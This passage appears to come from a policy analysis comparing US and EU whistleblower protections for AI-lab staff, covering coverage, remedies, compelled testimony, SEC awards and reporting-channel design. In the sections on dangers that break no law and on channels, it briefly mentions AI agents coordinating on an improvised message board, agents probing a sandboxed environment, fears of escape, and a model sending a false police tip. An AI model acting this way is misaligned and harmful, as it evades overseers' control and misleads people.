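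| RAISE Act, with New York's section 740 | RAISE takes effect in January 2027; section 740 is in force | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
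| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and perhaps substantial dangers |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and volunteers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including acts that defeat a law's purpose |

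The Great American AI Act gets a "perhaps" because the draft from the U.S. House of Representatives oddly protects the kinds of disclosures described in a statute for federal employees. That statute covers disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to the public. A court might apply the same standard to AI staff, or it might decide that a statute about civil servants can't apply to them.

The rules on where to report, and on what happens after retaliation, also differ:

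| Law or bill | Where staff can report | Remedy | Whether compelled answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Court orders against the company, and legal fees | Probably, if the answer reveals a covered danger or breach |
| Section 740 | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation | Yes, in a public body's investigation of the reported conduct |
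| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Yes, in a related investigation by an agency or Congress |
| Great American AI Act | The same | The same | The same |
| EU Directive | The employer's channel, a national authority or the AI Office, and the public in some cases | Varies by country; the employer must disprove retaliation | Unclear, but probably if the answer reveals a breach |

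Under both federal proposals, a worker first complains to the labour secretary and can sue if the secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days. The worker must show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the disclosure. Neither proposal lets an employer use a contract to take these rights away or to force the dispute into private arbitration.

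The EU Directive covers the most people and is the only one of the five to protect public disclosure expressly. A worker can go public if the authorities don't act within the deadline, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. However, the Directive works through the national law of each member state. An engineer in San Francisco can use the anonymous reporting tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025, but a European court is unlikely to get her job back if her American employer finds out. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the permitted recipients, and section 1833(b) covers only disclosures to American officials and lawyers.

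### When a compelled answer is a protected disclosure

None of the American texts requires a disclosure to be voluntary, so a witness doesn't lose protection just because she answered under subpoena. Her protection can still depend on who asked the questions and what they were about.

Under SB 53, whether an employee's answer is protected depends on its content. A covered employee reveals a breach of the act if she tells the FTC that her company skipped a test required by its published safety plan, but might not if she says that an executive misled colleagues about a legal review, as Mira Murati testified about Altman. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, expressly covers testimony before a public body, but only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a violation of law. This applies even if the investigators already knew about the violation,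 because the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Kolla's*, a 2023 case about a bartender's unpaid wages, that an employee can "disclose" something the listener already knows.

The federal proposals are broader because they protect testifying in a related investigation, whatever the witness says. But they cover only investigations and cases brought by agencies, the Justice Department or Congress. They would not cover the depositions in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, because Musk is a private party.

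The Great American AI Act leaves its own licensed auditors off the list of people to whom staff can safely report. An engineer who told an auditor about an overruled objection would have less protection than if she had told a member of Congress. Staff who talk to METR face the same problem under Grassley's bill. If Congress expects outside evaluators to question staff, it should add them to the list.

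The SEC's rules require anyone suing over retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the agency's whistleblower programme, to have given the agency information in writing before the employer retaliated. A witness who had only answered questions aloud might not qualify, so her lawyer would be wise to send a written statement too. Staff of listed companies have separate protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers people who help federal agencies investigate suspected fraud on shareholders.

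### Does SB 53 cover too few people?

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects. Earlier versions included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

In the invented case of model K, SB 53 would cover the researcher who ran the April test, the colleague who checked its grading and their team leader, because all three assess risk. The executive who approved the report is probably covered too, as someone who manages risk. The report's editor is a doubtful case, and the engineer who set up the model for the run almost certainly falls outside the definition.

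A larger gap is that SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, such as the engineers at the outside partner that built Anthropic's faulty tests. It may also exclude many people who use unreleased models every day and might be the first to notice something strange, because their job descriptions don't include risk.

Section 1102.5 weakens the criticism considerably, because it protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. The engineer who set up model K would therefore be protected if she reported that the company had published a misleading safety claim. She would not be protected if she reported a danger that broke no rule, and independent contractors generally aren't protected at all. The criticism is strongest for dangers that no law covers, where an early warning would also be most useful.

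The narrow definition might reduce the number of false alarms a regulator receives, because risk staff are more likely than others to understand what they are seeing. But a requirement of reasonable belief already screens out many false alarms without excluding a well-informed contractor.

SB 53 usefully requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on the status of their reports, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. It also exempts covered employees' reports from requests under the state's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain one that way.

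The Great American AI Act would have put these protections in doubt by overriding, for three years, state laws on AI model development. A document from Representative Lori Trahan's office, quoted by ArcaMax, said that Washington could implement whistleblower standards better than the states. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably have survived, because the draft spared laws of general application. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have displaced state AI laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts whistleblower protection among that bill's problems, though it had praised the earlier draft's section for covering the whole industry without an expiry date. None of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

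### Dangers that break no law

Suppose one of the people who saw OpenAI's agent using an improvised message board in late May had warned a federal agency that the agents might soon break into another company. No break-in had happened yet, and she might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was violating. California's general law would probably not have protected her.

SB 53 might not have protected her either. Its danger test covers only catastrophic risks, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that under the state laws the harm must come from a single incident. Warnings about a break-in at one company, or about a model that helped thousands of criminals commit small frauds, would rarely meet that test. She would have had better protection in New York if she reasonably believed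 that the agents endangered public safety.

In a letter supporting Grassley's bill, 22 organisations said that technology staff had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Lawmakers can protect staff who report such conduct by covering reports of danger, as Grassley's bill does, or by placing broad safety duties on companies so that more dangers count as violations. The EU has done the latter, so a worker who sees a company ignoring a systemic risk can report a possible breach of the AI Act.

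Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code may already protect some American AI staff. It covers employees of federal contractors, and several frontier developers sell to the government. The disclosures it protects include those about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. However, a court might require the danger to be connected to the government contract, and the section excludes intelligence work. The Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) records a House debate that year on a bill to protect contractors' staff when a federal employee orders a reprisal against them. Such protection could matter at a developer whose largest customers include the government.

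### Is "substantial danger" too vague?

A company may object that it can't tell in advance which disclosures it has to tolerate. Experts disagree widely about the risks of AI, so almost any employee could find a respectable expert who shares their fears. A mistaken alarm might still expose secrets or delay a safe product.

Federal employees have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger." In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about a police chief's warnings over staffing on a parkway and elsewhere, a federal appeals court said to consider how likely the harm is, when it might happen, and how serious it would be. A warning that a particular test environment has an open internet connection, and that agents are already probing it, would do well on all three factors. A general fear that AI will one day escape human control would probably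 fail as too remote.

The test is hard to apply between those cases. If half of a safety team puts the chance of a serious incident at 1% and the other half at 20%, a judge has no easy way to decide whether the harm was likely. The reasonable belief requirement helps, since the judge only has to decide whether a sensible person with the employee's knowledge could have thought it was. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, staff wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

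Grassley's bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues argue that this wording makes the employee prove both the danger and the company's poor response, and that an employer could point to almost any action as a response. They recommend deleting the phrase. It does add uncertainty, but it also gives companies a reason to fix problems quickly. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law has a similar weakness. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, criticised its whistleblower provisions for depending on a "severe risk" that the proposal doesn't define.

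The danger test does the least harm when reports go to people who must keep them confidential. A mistaken warning takes up a few hours of an official's time, but the same warning in a newspaper could do a company far more damage. This is a good reason to set stricter conditions for going public, as the EU does.

### What staff stand to lose

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy a California rule under which a court presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of the employee's report. The employer could rebut the presumption, but it would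 have to produce its evidence.

Double back pay may also be too little for staff who are paid largely in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose the company fires an engineer unlawfully and she is out of work for a year. If a court counted only her cash salary, double back pay would come to about $557,000, the same as her normal pay for the year with equity included. She might also lose equity that would have vested in later years. Grassley's bill doesn't mention equity, and the case law is unsettled, so Gitau and colleagues want the text to include it.

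Many AI researchers also live in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. After losing a job, someone on an H-1B visa, the most common kind for such workers, generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave. Winning a retaliation case two years later would do little to help. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary permission to stay and work while a complaint is pending. This would remove one of the strongest reasons for silence, but officials would need to watch for weak complaints filed mainly to gain time.

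Outside evaluators have almost no protection from the developer they examine. Grassley's bill regulates only the employer that pays the worker, and METR pays its own researchers. If Anthropic ended METR's access over something a researcher reported, the researcher would have no obvious claim. Gitau and colleagues would extend the law to anyone a developer gives access to under a written agreement. Congress made a similar fix in 2010 by confirming that Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of a listed company's subsidiaries. By then the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary.

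### Retaliation as a crime

Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), anyone who deliberately retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime can go to prison for up to ten years. The statute expressly covers interfering with someone's job, so a manager who fired an engineer for telling the FBI about deleted logs could face prosecution personally.

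The offence applies only if the information concerns a federal crime, so it may not protect an engineer who tells the FTC about a misleading safety claim or someone who warns Congress about a dangerous model. Prosecutors must also prove the manager's motive beyond a reasonable doubt.

The law against witness tampering, 18 U.S.C. 1512, is often more useful before an interview. It covers threats or corrupt persuasion meant to change or prevent testimony in an official proceeding, including one before Congress or a federal agency. A manager who told an engineer to give a false account of a meeting when she testified at an FTC hearing could be committing this crime.

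Witnesses can occasionally sue as well. In *Haddle v. Garrison* (1998), a man claimed his employer had fired him for obeying a grand jury subpoena and to keep him from testifying at trial. The Supreme Court let him sue under a civil rights statute even though the company could otherwise have fired him at any time. That statute protects witnesses in federal courts but not in agency hearings.

### Paying for tips

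The SEC pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. An award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In the 2023 financial year the agency awarded almost $600 million, including $279 million to one person. It awarded $255 million to 47 people in 2024 and less than half of that in 2025.

To earn an award, a person must come forward voluntarily, which means before the SEC, Congress or another federal authority asks them about the subject. An engineer who waits for a friendly subpoena therefore gains legal protection but probably gives up the award. A lawyer who knows both rules would advise her to send the SEC a tip first and accept the subpoena afterwards.

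The SEC's whistleblower programme often takes years to decide on awards, and the agency publishes little about who receives them and why. The law professor Alexander Platt has found that a small number of law firms, some staffed by former SEC officials, represent a large share of the winners. The promise of money also attracts low-quality tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the agency received in 2024.

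For AI safety, the main problem is that awards depend on penalties. A tip that stops a dangerous launch may lead to no fine, and so no award, while someone who waits until the damage is done could earn millions. Basing awards on the size of the danger avoided would be fairer, but nobody could measure the danger reliably. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting a worker's equity vest early instead, which would at least cover what the worker risked.

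### Anonymous reports

An anonymous report protects its author only as long as nobody can work out who wrote it, which is hard to ensure at an AI developer. Access logs record who opened a document and when. If four people read the April results for model K before a report about those results reached the regulator, the company can narrow its search to those four. It could also use a language model to compare the report's style with employees' messages. A careful author uses a personal device and includes only facts that many colleagues know.

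Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove, because a worker normally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report. A worker who later needs protection will have to come forward, so it helps to keep dated proof of the report somewhere safe. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but a tipster who wants an award must submit the tip through a lawyer.

The main difficulty with a single anonymous letter is that the official who receives it can't ask the writer questions. The AI Office's tool gives each writer a private inbox, so officials can ask for a date or a file name, as they might in a first interview, without learning who the writer is.

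### What a reporting channel needs

Existing channels provide different parts of a good system. The AI Office accepts reports securely in every official EU language. The EU Directive generally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. SB 53 requires monthly updates. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets staff consult an independent expert anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The Initiative also helps staff find lawyers.

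Three months is too slow if an employee expects a dangerous launch next week, so a channel for AI staff needs an emergency route. The channel must also handle false reports written by machines, like the tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police. The office that receives a report needs either investigative powers or a quick way to reach someone who has them. Otherwise it can do little more than ask the company whether the report is true, which may reveal who wrote it.

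| What a channel needs | A reasonable standard | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure intake | Encrypted, usable from a personal device, with an anonymous inbox for follow-up questions | Ask outside experts to identify the author of a trial report |
| Technical triage | Someone who can read model test results sees each report within two working days | Send a realistic report about a missing test run and check whether anyone understands it |
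| Deadlines | Acknowledgement in seven days, a decision in three months, and a 24-hour route for urgent dangers | Publish how often the office meets them |
| Feedback | A monthly message that at least confirms whether the inquiry is still open | Ask past authors whether they would report again |
| Independent legal advice | Free advice before reporting, from a lawyer the employer doesn't pay, on contracts, equity and visas | Check whether the lawyers also work for AI developers |
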